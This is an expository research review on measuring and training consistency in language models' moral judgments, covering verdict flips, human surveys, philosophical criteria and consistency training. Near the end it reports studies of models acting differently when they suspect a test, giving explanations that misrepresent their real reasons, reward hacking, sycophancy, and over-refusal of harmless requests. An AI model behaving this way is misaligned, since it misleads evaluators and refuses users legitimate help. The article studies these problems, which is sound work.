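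Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model's sensitivity to context is independent of its base preference. The data can't establish this, because the intervals are wide with 22 models. At the extremes of those intervals, the shift could differ by nearly six points between models with base rates of 30 and 50 percent, which is as large as many of the shifts.

Equal shifts also don't produce equal numbers of flips, because dilemmas that start near one half flip most easily. In the seven closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, an average of 5.8 percent of dilemmas started within ten points of one half, compared with 14.1 percent in the 15 open-weight models. Models with more of these close cases generally flipped more often, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few close cases and still flipped often when a variant described suffering or spelled out consequences.

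In one place the paper treats flips from firm starting points as a real change in moral priorities, but in another it explains the models' sensitivity as imitation of patterns in text. The second explanation fits a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. Adding the phrase "sleepless nights and anxiety" moved some GPT-4 and Claude models from one verdict in every run to the opposite verdict in every run. Anxiety is a reason to act, but it is surprising that a few words about it completely settled an ambiguous case. In other dilemmas the models hardly moved. When a military order told the reader to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three kinds of context strongly affected people's verdicts but barely affected the models'.

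### How people's shifts compare

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, which involved killing, depriving someone of freedom, breaking the law or neglecting a duty. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma. The table gives the average shift towards breaking the rule, in percentage points. The models' figures come from the 108 dilemmas with all three variants.

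| Group | Consequences | Suffering | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

People's judgments shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, while models' judgments shifted most when the prompt spelled out the consequences. The choice of rules doesn't explain the models' pattern, since spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on models for three of the four rules in the survey.

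The ranking for people is much less certain. The 95 percent intervals run from 4 to 13 points for consequences, 4 to 18 for suffering and 5 to 19 for relationships, so they overlap heavily. The sample was also 86 percent European and mostly under 35. Participants were told to follow their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer note that this may have weakened the effect of consequences, because people tend to weigh those more deliberately.

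The researchers then asked whether models that agree with people on the base cases also shift in the same dilemmas as people. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, in 65 percent of the base cases. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed in only 35 percent, yet its shifts in response to suffering followed people's more closely than any other model's did, with a correlation of 0.61. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the two kinds of agreement are largely separate.

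Their figures for all 22 models support a weaker claim. The average of each model's three shift correlations correlates with its base agreement at about 0.6. Models that agreed more with people on the base cases tended to shift more like them, but the exceptions were large enough that neither measure can replace the other.

The sample is too small to say much about individual dilemmas. If the 132 participants were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 people judged each one. The standard error of the shift in a single dilemma would then be about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Reducing it to three points would take more than 500 people per version.

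### When the narrator has feelings

In Contextual MoralChoice, the people who suffer are those whom breaking the rule would help. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, instead varied the feelings of the person who acts. In one case, the narrator buys a pedigree puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, and feels joy in one version and remorse in another. Seven models rated how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

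Positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones usually lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, at +1.21 and −1.15 points, and much smaller in GPT-5.1, at +0.12 and −0.24. But remorse, a negative emotion, led the models to rate acts as more acceptable, and relief, a positive one, could lead them to rate acts as less acceptable, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected blame.

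Remorse may matter if the question is how much blame the narrator deserves, but it is hard to see how it could make buying the puppy more acceptable.

A second test avoids this difficulty. Saim and Jiang took groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable, and added the same emotion to all four. For example, the speaker expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary (reasonable) or because the speaker cheated on him (unreasonable). An emotion shared by all four claims is no reason to reverse their order, but models rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20 percent of groups. The figure was only 3 or 4 percent for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and some of those reversals may be noise.

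Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share this pattern. Four annotators rated 100 situations, and their average ratings rose slightly with both positive and negative emotions. Four people are too few to settle the question. The annotators also rated all three versions of each situation, which may have encouraged them to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately.

### Reporting a stranger, a friend or a brother

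A relationship can also be a reason to stay silent. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The crime has four levels of severity, which for assault run from a shove to a beating that breaks bones. A tester who recorded "closeness" both here and in the counsellor's case would be mixing two dimensions, because closeness to the offender is a reason not to report the crime, while closeness to the target is a reason to warn them.

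Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. Each combination of question, severity and closeness had 27 prompts, for a total of 1,296.

The models favoured reporting more often as the crime became more severe and less often as the offender became closer to the witness, whether they were asked what is right, what people would do or what they would do themselves. But closeness had little effect on their judgements of what is right, and every model's median reporting rate on that question was above 90 percent. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and much less often when the offender was close. In one case where a burglar was the witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini judged that reporting him was right but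 predicted that people wouldn't, out of loyalty. The models' own choices resembled their judgements of what is right.

It is consistent to believe that people often fail to do what is right, although the paper calls this gap an inconsistency. People see the same gap in themselves, as the title of *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) suggests. In *Punish or Protect?* (2019), Weidman, Sowden and colleagues found across ten studies with 2,847 participants that people expected to protect someone close who had behaved immorally, particularly after severe acts of theft or sexual harassment. A boundary map based on "Do people report it?" should therefore differ from one based on "Is it right to report it?"

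Four annotators judged whether the crime should be reported in 80 of the cases, and their answers closely matched the models' predictions of what people would do. Because the annotators judged what should be done, the match doesn't show that the models predict behaviour accurately. The paper also gives the number of runs per prompt as three in one place and one in another, which leaves the noise floor unclear.

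### Partiality in an adviser that serves everyone

One argument for letting family ties change a verdict is that a parent has obligations to a child that a stranger doesn't have, and advice that ignored them would be bad advice for that parent. Taking those obligations into account need not favour anyone in particular, because every user can get the same advice to give extra weight to their own family.

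Most people seem to think that obligations depend on relationships. In four studies, *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) found that people rated someone who acted impartially as less moral than someone who favoured a person close to them. But in *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020), participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, unless the person had to choose between the two. They then thought worse of someone who chose the stranger.

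The case against partiality is that a model also advises the people whom a user's choice would harm. Suppose a medicine is scarce and a hundred parents ask whether to jump the queue for a sick child. If the model tells all of them to do so, the children whose parents waited lose their places. A friend who gave this advice to one parent would do little damage, but advice to millions of users works more like a public rule. The model also can't verify family ties, so a user who learns that it permits more for the sake of family can falsely claim to be helping a relative.

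These objections are strongest when partiality means breaking a rule that protects other people. They hardly apply to a user who wants to spend their own time or money on a relative. The counsellor's case is harder. Suppose a model recommends warning the counsellor's sister if she is at risk of broken bones, but warning a stranger only if the risk is a permanent disability or worse. Loyalty is a fair reason to warn the sister if counsellors may choose whether to warn about broken bones. But if every target is owed that warning, the model is wrong not to recommend it for the stranger.

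A tester can also make the client the counsellor's brother, to check whether the model is being partial or is just more willing to act whenever a prompt mentions family. A partial model should then recommend a warning less often. If it recommends one more often instead, loyalty is a poor explanation for the earlier flip.

### Whether human boundaries should be the standard

Sauter and Schirmer consider three responses to the gaps between models and people: moving the models' boundaries to match people's, having models refuse to answer moral dilemmas, and having them apply rules rigidly whatever the context. The choice matters in practice because they also show that changing a model's internal activations can raise or lower its sensitivity to context. But they warn against treating their survey results as an ideal, because people's preference for their own group may be a bias that models should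 not copy.

People's verdicts also flip for reasons that few would defend. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease would kill 800 people, and participants chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Another scenario offered a similar choice after a nuclear accident.

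Among the philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the options were stated as lives saved, and 79 percent chose it when the same options were stated as deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 percent, so the majority verdict flipped in both groups.

The order of the cases also affected participants' ratings. They rated two ways of sacrificing one person to save five, diverting a runaway boxcar with a switch and pushing someone in front of it. When the switch came first, 24 percent gave both acts the same moral rating, compared with 45 percent when the push came first. Philosophers were about as susceptible to this effect as the other academics, and those who specialised in ethics or claimed expertise on these problems were no less susceptible. Making participants wait at least 15 seconds and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce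 the effect.

Some of these effects may be more reasonable than they look. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, which would justify different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because experts who knew the standard problem were just as susceptible. The wording also had less effect on the second scenario participants saw, though it was just as ambiguous there.

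The evidence that case order matters is weaker for general principles than for verdicts on cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the same researchers found that the order of the cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed. The later study didn't reproduce this for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among philosophers, 59 percent endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62 percent after the other.

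Researchers can remove some of these distortions with better surveys. They can randomise the order and wording for people, as they already do for models, and look for thresholds that don't change. They can also ask directly whether a feature should matter. Someone who would protect a brother may still think it wrong to do so, and if researchers recorded only the choice, they would be holding models to a standard that the person rejects.

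People would still disagree about loyalty and promises even in careful surveys, so few people may accept an average human threshold. But every standard relies partly on human judgement. Calling the disease result a bias, for example, depends on people's judgement that counting deaths instead of survivors should make no difference.

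## What makes a flip principled or arbitrary

People who disagree about loyalty and promises can still agree that cases alike in all relevant respects deserve the same verdict. If a counsellor should warn one target but not another, some relevant difference between the two situations must explain why. A flip is therefore an error if no such difference explains it. It may also be an error when there is a relevant difference, because something else may have changed the model's verdict.

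### Why like cases need like verdicts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* begins with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to be right if it matches the first in every non-ethical respect, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust and all the consequences. Philosophers call this idea supervenience, meaning that two acts cannot differ ethically unless they also differ in some other way. Henry Sidgwick thought that physics might have to accept brute facts, but that in judgements of right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". James Klagge restated the idea as a rule about making judgements, under which anyone who treats two situations as ethically different while believing them otherwise identical makes a mistake.

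Supervenience requires some difference between cases that receive opposite verdicts, but it does not specify which differences count. Opposite verdicts on an identical prompt therefore violate it. A flip between a client named Daniel and a client named Peter is consistent with it, because the names differ.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare came closer to specifying them. He held that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes one must accept the same judgement in every case of the same kind, whoever is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that a universal rule can be narrow. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers fewer situations than "Always tell the truth", but both apply to everyone. A rule for the counsellor could have a threshold and several exceptions and still be universal.

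The rule "warn anyone threatened by a client called Peter" also applies to everyone. Hare excluded such artificial rules with a version of the Golden Rule. Suppose Ann owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If Ben judges that he ought to imprison Ann, he must accept that Carl ought to imprison him, and he probably won't. The argument still works if Ben owes nothing, because he must accept the rule for an imagined case in which he is in debt.

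The same test distinguishes a flip that depends on a name from one that depends on how serious the threatened injury is. Someone who might turn out to be Daniel's target has no reason to accept a rule that protects only Peter's target. But someone who might turn out to be either the client or the target could accept a rule that keeps minor threats secret and reveals grave ones, because it gives weight to both positions. Hare went on to derive a form of utilitarianism from this argument, though many philosophers doubted that the logic of "ought" could support that conclusion. A tester can challenge a proposed difference by asking who could accept the rule behind it, without adopting Hare's utilitarianism.

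### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a difference that survives this challenge may not have caused the flip. In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them based on morally relevant considerations). UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, explains the paper in an interview with co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. The researchers argue that competence is likely the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, which would matter if a hospital used one to allocate organs for transplant.

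The facsimile problem makes competence hard to establish. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that its answers come from the reasoning they appear to express. Researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the relevant considerations.

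Haas and colleagues call another difficulty moral multidimensionality, meaning that a verdict depends on many interacting considerations. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They therefore propose test questions in which both morally relevant and irrelevant details can be swapped, and they recommend repeating each scenario in different wordings and formats. A boundary map does much of this and adds ordered levels.

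Some philosophers would object to the word "competence". According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, current models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Calling a flip principled requires only that the verdict depends on the facts that justify it.

### Five conditions

A flip is principled only if a morally relevant difference both supports the new verdict and caused the flip. In the table, relevance and direction concern whether the difference supports the verdict, while paraphrase, recurrence and prediction provide evidence about whether it caused the flip. The flips in the table are invented examples.

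| Condition | A flip that passes | A flip that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the changed feature matters morally | Silence becomes "warn" when the threatened injury changes from broken bones to a permanent disability | Silence becomes "warn" when the session moves from Tuesday to Thursday and the attack is still two days away |
| Direction: the verdict moves the way the reason points | Silence becomes "warn" when the chance that the client will act rises from 10 to 60 percent | Silence becomes "warn" when an ordinary promise of confidentiality becomes a solemn one |
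| Paraphrase: the flip survives rewording | The verdict flips however the prompt describes the disability | The verdict flips at "permanent disability" but not at "she will never walk again" |
| Recurrence: the flip appears in other cases with the same feature | The verdict also flips when a physiotherapist or a tutor has made the same promise | The verdict flips for the counsellor, but the model tells the physiotherapist to keep even a death threat secret |
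| Prediction: the model's stated reason predicts the flip in advance | The model recommends silence about broken bones because they heal, and the verdict flips for an injury that doesn't | The model recommends silence because the client has no plan, but the verdict stays the same when he has one and flips only when the injury is worse |

The tester should decide which features are relevant, and which way each should push the verdict, before running the model, because almost any flip can look reasonable afterwards. If a counsellor's solemn promise led the model to favour warning the target, the tester might decide that such a serious counsellor must also take the target's safety seriously. Some features favour different sides in different contexts, so the tester has to set the expected direction for each case.

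Using another model to decide which features matter would be circular, because the tester would first have to know that the model can judge this correctly. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* calls this a bootstrapping problem. People can mark the features instead, and the tester can treat any feature they disagree about as disputed.

For the paraphrase condition, it helps to separate a word from the fact it describes, which in the running example are "permanent" and the disability. One variant can state that the target will never walk again, which keeps the fact without the word. Another can describe broken bones and mention that the counsellor has a permanent post at the clinic, which keeps only the word. If the warn rate stays near 90 percent for the first variant and 45 percent for the second (illustrative figures, like all the rates here), the injury is the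 likelier cause of the flip. If the rates change to 40 and 70 percent, the word is the likelier cause.

A small shift in the threshold between wordings is no reason to reject a flip. On the curve fitted to the running example, lowering the threshold from 3.07 to 2.97 would raise the warn rate for broken bones to 52 percent. The flip would then appear one level earlier, although the threshold had moved by only a tenth of a level. Comparing fitted thresholds avoids mistaking this small shift for a large one.

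When a flip does not recur in a new case, something about that case may justify the different result. A physiotherapist has less training in judging threats than a counsellor, which might justify a higher threshold for reporting them, but hardly silence about a planned killing. A tester who accepts such an explanation should check it with another profession that has equally little of this training.

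A flip that fails on relevance or direction is not principled. If it fails on paraphrase or recurrence, the feature is probably not the whole cause. Failing only on prediction is less serious, because a verdict can depend on the right fact even if the model's explanation leaves that fact out.

### When the verdict should flip and doesn't

A model that recommended a warning in every case would never flip arbitrarily, but its recommendation would be wrong if the "threat" was a line from the client's novel.

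A fact is decisive when it removes the only serious reason for the current verdict. Learning that the client was reading from his novel removes the reason to warn, and the client's permission to warn the target removes the promise as a reason for silence. Someone who thinks confidentiality is absolute can consistently recommend silence at every level of severity, but even they need a new reason for it once the client has given permission.

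Many missing flips are harmless. A beating is a stronger reason to warn than a bruise, but it may not be strong enough, so staying silent in both cases is defensible. The warn rate is more informative than the verdict. If the rate falls from 98 to 60 percent when the threat comes from a novel, the model has responded to that fact but given it too little weight. If the rate stays at 98 percent, the tester can ask in a separate run whether anyone is in danger. A correct answer would suggest that the model can interpret the fact but does not use it in the verdict.

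The five conditions apply here with small changes. The tester should declare in advance that the fact is decisive, state it in several wordings, and try it in other cases, such as a lawyer whose client writes thrillers. The model's stated reasons also help show whether a flip is principled. If a model recommends a warning "because her life is in danger", that reason implies that the verdict should flip when her life is not in danger.

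Consistency tests can reward this fault. Suppose one model's verdict flips on nine of ten decisive changes and one of ten irrelevant ones, while another's flips on one of the decisive changes and none of the irrelevant ones. A test that used only irrelevant changes would score the second model higher. Subtracting the flip rate on irrelevant changes from the flip rate on decisive ones gives 0.8 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

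### Finding the facts that matter

A verdict may also fail to flip because the model did not identify the decisive fact. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how well models identify morally relevant features. In the first, six models and 22 members of the public analysed 12 moral vignettes from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any missing information. A separate group of 590 people then compared the analyses in pairs. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes and 586 new assessors, and added analyses by professional philosophers.

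The table shows how often each model's analysis would beat the public's at identifying relevant features, calculated from the coefficients Kilov and colleagues report. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
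| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal and conclude that tidy test cases may make models look better than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than the public at weighting the features of the new vignettes, but no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

The cause of the reversal is less certain. In a 2025 version of the paper, Kilov and colleagues say they deliberately included irrelevant information in the new vignettes. The published version omits this step from its list of methods, although its abstract still describes relevant features embedded among irrelevant details. GPT-4o also rewrote the new vignettes to remove morally loaded language. Unfamiliar stories, missing cue words and distracting details could each have lowered the scores.

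The comparison was also demanding for the models, because the researchers picked the best human response to each vignette but used each model's first response. The assessors may not have been able to recognise good analysis, since they rated the philosophers no higher than the public. On average, 73 percent of assessors agreed on the winner of a comparison, whereas eight assessors choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64 percent.

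These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence is more favourable. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed MoReBench, another test of moral reasoning, and attributed part of the benchmark's sceptical result to the wording and coverage of its scoring rubric. The paper found that current models can identify and weigh the considerations in structured dilemmas, but left open how they perform in messier settings. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* offers the opinion that frontier models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and invites readers to check this by talking to one. So a current model is unlikely to overlook a decisive fact in a short, tidy version of the counsellor's case, though it might in a long conversation.

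### Whether stated reasons predict verdicts

A model's explanation of why its verdict flipped may be wrong, although asking for one is simpler than running more variants. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on this problem. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's step-by-step explanation could misrepresent what had caused its answer. Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025 with models trained to reason before answering, including DeepSeek R1.

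A model's verdict can also depend on whether it gives its reasons before or after its decision. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave dozens of models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. When the two groups differed in size, the models saved the larger one 79 percent of the time if they reasoned first and 64 percent if they decided first. Reasons given before the decision appealed more to duties and equal treatment, while those given afterwards appealed more to outcomes.

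Reasons given before the decision were also more strongly correlated with how often a model saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that these reasons reflect the decision process more faithfully, but note that correlation cannot establish cause. The correlation is also across whole models, so it shows that models mentioning the number of lives more often tend to save more lives, but not that this reason determined any particular decision. Because the order of reasons and decision changed the decisions themselves, a tester should collect reasons in the same format as the verdicts on the map.

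Kasat and colleagues compared reasons with choices more directly, using 13 models and six classic dilemmas. Another model sorted each explanation into one of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of explanations. Reasons and choices were fairly closely associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers considered typical of lower stages.

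That mismatch is weak evidence of incoherence, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. In his best-known dilemma, a man could steal a drug for his dying wife out of principle or because he expects to get away with it. Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and described the responses as logically indistinguishable. But two answers can appeal to human dignity and still recommend opposite actions, so a constant stage does not show that a model's verdicts were unaffected by the facts.

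Neither study used stated reasons to predict flips. A tester could do so in four steps:

1. Run the seed case, ask for reasons before the verdict, and record them.
2. Show the reasons to someone who has seen no other verdicts, and ask which variants on a list will flip.
3. Show the same seed case and list to another person without the reasons.
4. Run the variants in fresh sessions and score both sets of predictions.

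The test needs someone who hasn't seen the reasons because many flips are easy to guess. Suppose 8 of 20 variants flip. Predicting "no flip" every time would be right 12 times, and a sensible reader who had seen only the case might be right 15 times. If the person with the reasons scores 16, the reasons added almost nothing. A score of 19 would be more promising, but with so few variants it could still be luck.

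Vague reasons should count as making no prediction. "Safety outweighs confidentiality here" fits almost any pattern of flips, whereas "the injury would heal" predicts that the verdict will flip if the injury is permanent, but not if the client threatens a different injury that heals just as well.

### Objections

Moral theories disagree about relevance, so judging whether a flip responds to a relevant feature, and in the right direction, depends partly on the tester's own ethics. But no serious moral theory gives weight to the order of the answer options, and the tester doesn't need to choose a theory to check whether a flip survives paraphrase, recurs or can be predicted. Where theories conflict, the tester can make the label conditional, such as "principled if loyalty counts".

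The chosen theory must also fit every verdict on the map. Absolute confidentiality would justify silence about a death threat, but it could not also justify a warning about a permanent disability. Libert and colleagues avoid the dispute by using structural measures, but these cannot show whether a threshold is in a sensible place. Haas and colleagues accept that no test will remove moral disagreement, and suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

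Another objection is that a model may reproduce the accepted answer to a famous dilemma. In the Californian case behind the duty to warn, a student told a university psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman. A tester can keep these details but add that the police have already told her about the threat and moved her to safety. The tester can also move the original moral problem to an unfamiliar setting, such as a fishing boat where a tutor hears the threat. A model that relies on the accepted answer is likely to fail at least one of these tests.

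If it passes both, its knowledge of the original case does not count against it. Law students also learn principles from famous cases, and they are judged on whether they can apply them elsewhere. Haas and colleagues likewise call for questions that models have not seen, such as one about artificial insemination and an unusual family tree. Questions stop being new once researchers publish them, so a tester should keep some variants private.

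A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that a model could hide its usual behaviour from evaluators, and a dilemma with two labelled options looks much like an evaluation. A tester can instead write the case as an ordinary request, in which a counsellor asks for help with session notes and mentions the threat in passing. Adding "This is an exercise for an ethics class" to half the runs would then show whether the appearance of a test changes the advice.

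If the verdict flips between the two versions, the map describes only how the model behaves in tests. If it doesn't, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests. Prompts alone cannot rule this out, so even a flip that meets all five conditions has been shown to be principled only in tests.

### Sorting the flips

The table classifies invented results from the counsellor's case. Some flips remain undecided because people disagree about what matters, and others because the tester needs more evidence.

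| What changes | What happens to the verdict | Other evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken bones become a permanent disability | Silence becomes "warn" | The flip survives rewording, recurs in other professions and matches a prediction from the model's reasons | Principled |
| The same change | Silence becomes "warn" | The flip survives rewording and recurs, but the model's reasons mentioned only the lack of a plan | Principled, with an unreliable explanation |
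| The client's name changes from Daniel to Peter | Silence becomes "warn" | The difference is well above the noise floor | Arbitrary |
| An ordinary promise becomes a solemn one | Silence becomes "warn" | Nothing else in the case has changed | Arbitrary |
| "Broken bones" becomes "permanent disability" | Silence becomes "warn" | The flip disappears when the prompt describes the same disability in other words | Arbitrary |
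| The threat turns out to be a line from a novel | "Warn" stays the same | The model correctly answers that nobody is in danger | Arbitrary failure to flip |
| The target becomes the counsellor's sister | Silence becomes "warn" | The flip survives rewording and recurs | Undecided, because people disagree about loyalty |
| A first-person account becomes a third-person one | Silence becomes "warn" | The new version also makes the threat sound better established | Undecided until the tester separates viewpoint from credibility |
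| The injury becomes very slightly worse | The warn rate rises from 48 to 53 percent | There were 100 runs of each version | Undecided, because chance could explain the difference |
| The client develops a detailed plan | Silence becomes "warn" | The flip disappears when the prompt looks like an ordinary request | Undecided until the tester knows whether the model is reacting to the test or to the extra text |

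## Using boundary maps in training

A developer who finds a bad flip on a boundary map can try to remove it with training, but different flips need different training. For example, teaching a model to ignore wording won't help it notice that a threat is only a line from a novel, and may make it less likely to notice.

| What the map shows | Remedy | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
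| The verdict flips when the wording changes | Training for invariance, so that both wordings get the same answer | Mostly factual questions and harmful requests |
| The verdict stays the same when a decisive fact changes | Pairs of cases that differ in that fact and have opposite answers | Film reviews and pairs of sentences |
| The threshold is in the wrong place | Clearer written guidance, or decided cases near the line | Content moderation |
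| People disagree about where the threshold belongs | Deferral, or an answer that presents both views | Mainly proposals |

Libert and colleagues similarly match remedies to their own measures. They suggest invariance training for a verdict that depends on the paraphrase. For one that flips and then flips back along a scale, they suggest training the model to grade its response to the stakes instead of sorting cases into two classes. They tested neither remedy. They argue that if a model's verdicts are only reactions to wording, training on outputs cannot be enough, and developers would have to rely on restrictions and safeguards around the model.

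### Training for invariance

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to two prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's answers:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and save its answer.
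2. Make a wrapped copy of the prompt by adding irrelevant text, such as the user's preference for a wrong option.
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped prompt.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations as it reads the prompt, and uses no answers. Its loss is

average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The idea came from a trial in which the team copied activations from the clean prompt into a run on the wrapped one. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

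The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained the model separately against wrong suggestions (first two columns of figures) and disguised harmful requests (last two). Preference training (last row) pushes the model towards its answer to the clean prompt and away from its answer to the wrapped one.

| Training | Resists wrong suggestions | Score on a knowledge test | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Answers harmless requests that look harmful |
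|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |

BCT almost eliminated compliance with the harmful requests, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless ones. Irpan and colleagues had left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in, and they expect that adding them would reduce refusals of harmless requests. BCT raised resistance to wrong suggestions more in a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, where it rose from 67.8 to 79.5 percent with no loss of knowledge.

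Paraphrases are harder to train on than added opinions, because neither wording is a neutral baseline. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for self-consistency, notes that a penalty written for user opinions can be redefined to cover paraphrases, but someone still has to choose what the wordings should agree on. If the developer chose the most common answer across all wordings of the counsellor's case, training would push the model towards always staying silent at level 3 (broken bones), where the illustrative warn rate is 45 percent, even though nobody had decided that silence was right. Training the model to warn at the same rate under every wording would remove the effect of phrasing without pushing a close case towards a single verdict.

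None of these experiments used moral dilemmas. The closest is *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which trained a model not to change its answer when the options were reordered. This training barely reduced the model's tendency to side with the narrator.

### When a model learns to ignore too much

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares BCT, ACT and two other consistency methods on two small open models. Each training prompt began with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". One of the other two methods rewards the model for choosing the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. This kind of rate matching would suit a boundary map. The method needs 256 samples per question.

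All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they also reduced how often the models followed correct hints by about as much. On questions that a model got wrong without help, the drop in following a correct hint ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues then changed the BCT targets to account for whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of hint.

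The benefit also depended on where the hint appeared. When the researchers moved it from the start of the prompt to the end, ACT removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect, and one BCT-trained model followed wrong hints more often than before training. Training with hints in four positions extended the benefit to hints at the end of the prompt, but in one model it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

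Part of this result may be unavoidable. A model that can't answer a factual question can't easily tell a right hint from a wrong one. Moral cases are different, because additions to the prompt often contain facts the model can assess. Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same verdict whether or not the counsellor adds "I'm sure he doesn't mean it". If the model learns to discount anything added about the client's intentions, it may also discount "he has apologised to her and moved abroad". The training set therefore also needs additions that look similar to the first but should change the verdict.

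Consistency training can also spread a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models various faults and then applied seven consistency methods. ACT cut reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. They suggest that changes to the prompt easily disrupt loophole-seeking, while agreeing with the user persists across them, so consistency training reinforces it. The rise in sycophancy averaged 20 points in Llama models without instruction training and was close to zero in their instruction-trained versions.

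A developer should therefore check that a threshold is in the right place before training the model to apply it consistently. If a model wrongly recommends silence about broken bones, consistency training could teach it to give the same wrong verdict for every wording of the case. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only prompts to which the model's original response was safe. With a moral dilemma, someone has to judge which original verdicts are acceptable, so the method loses much of the advantage of not needing labelled answers.

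### Pairs that differ in the decisive fact

Training on edited pairs predates today's chatbots. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to edit film reviews just enough to turn a positive review negative, or the reverse. Programs trained only on the original reviews did worse on the edited ones, while programs trained on both did well on both. Anything the editors left unchanged, such as the film's genre, appears equally often with each label in the combined data, so a program can't use it to guess the label.

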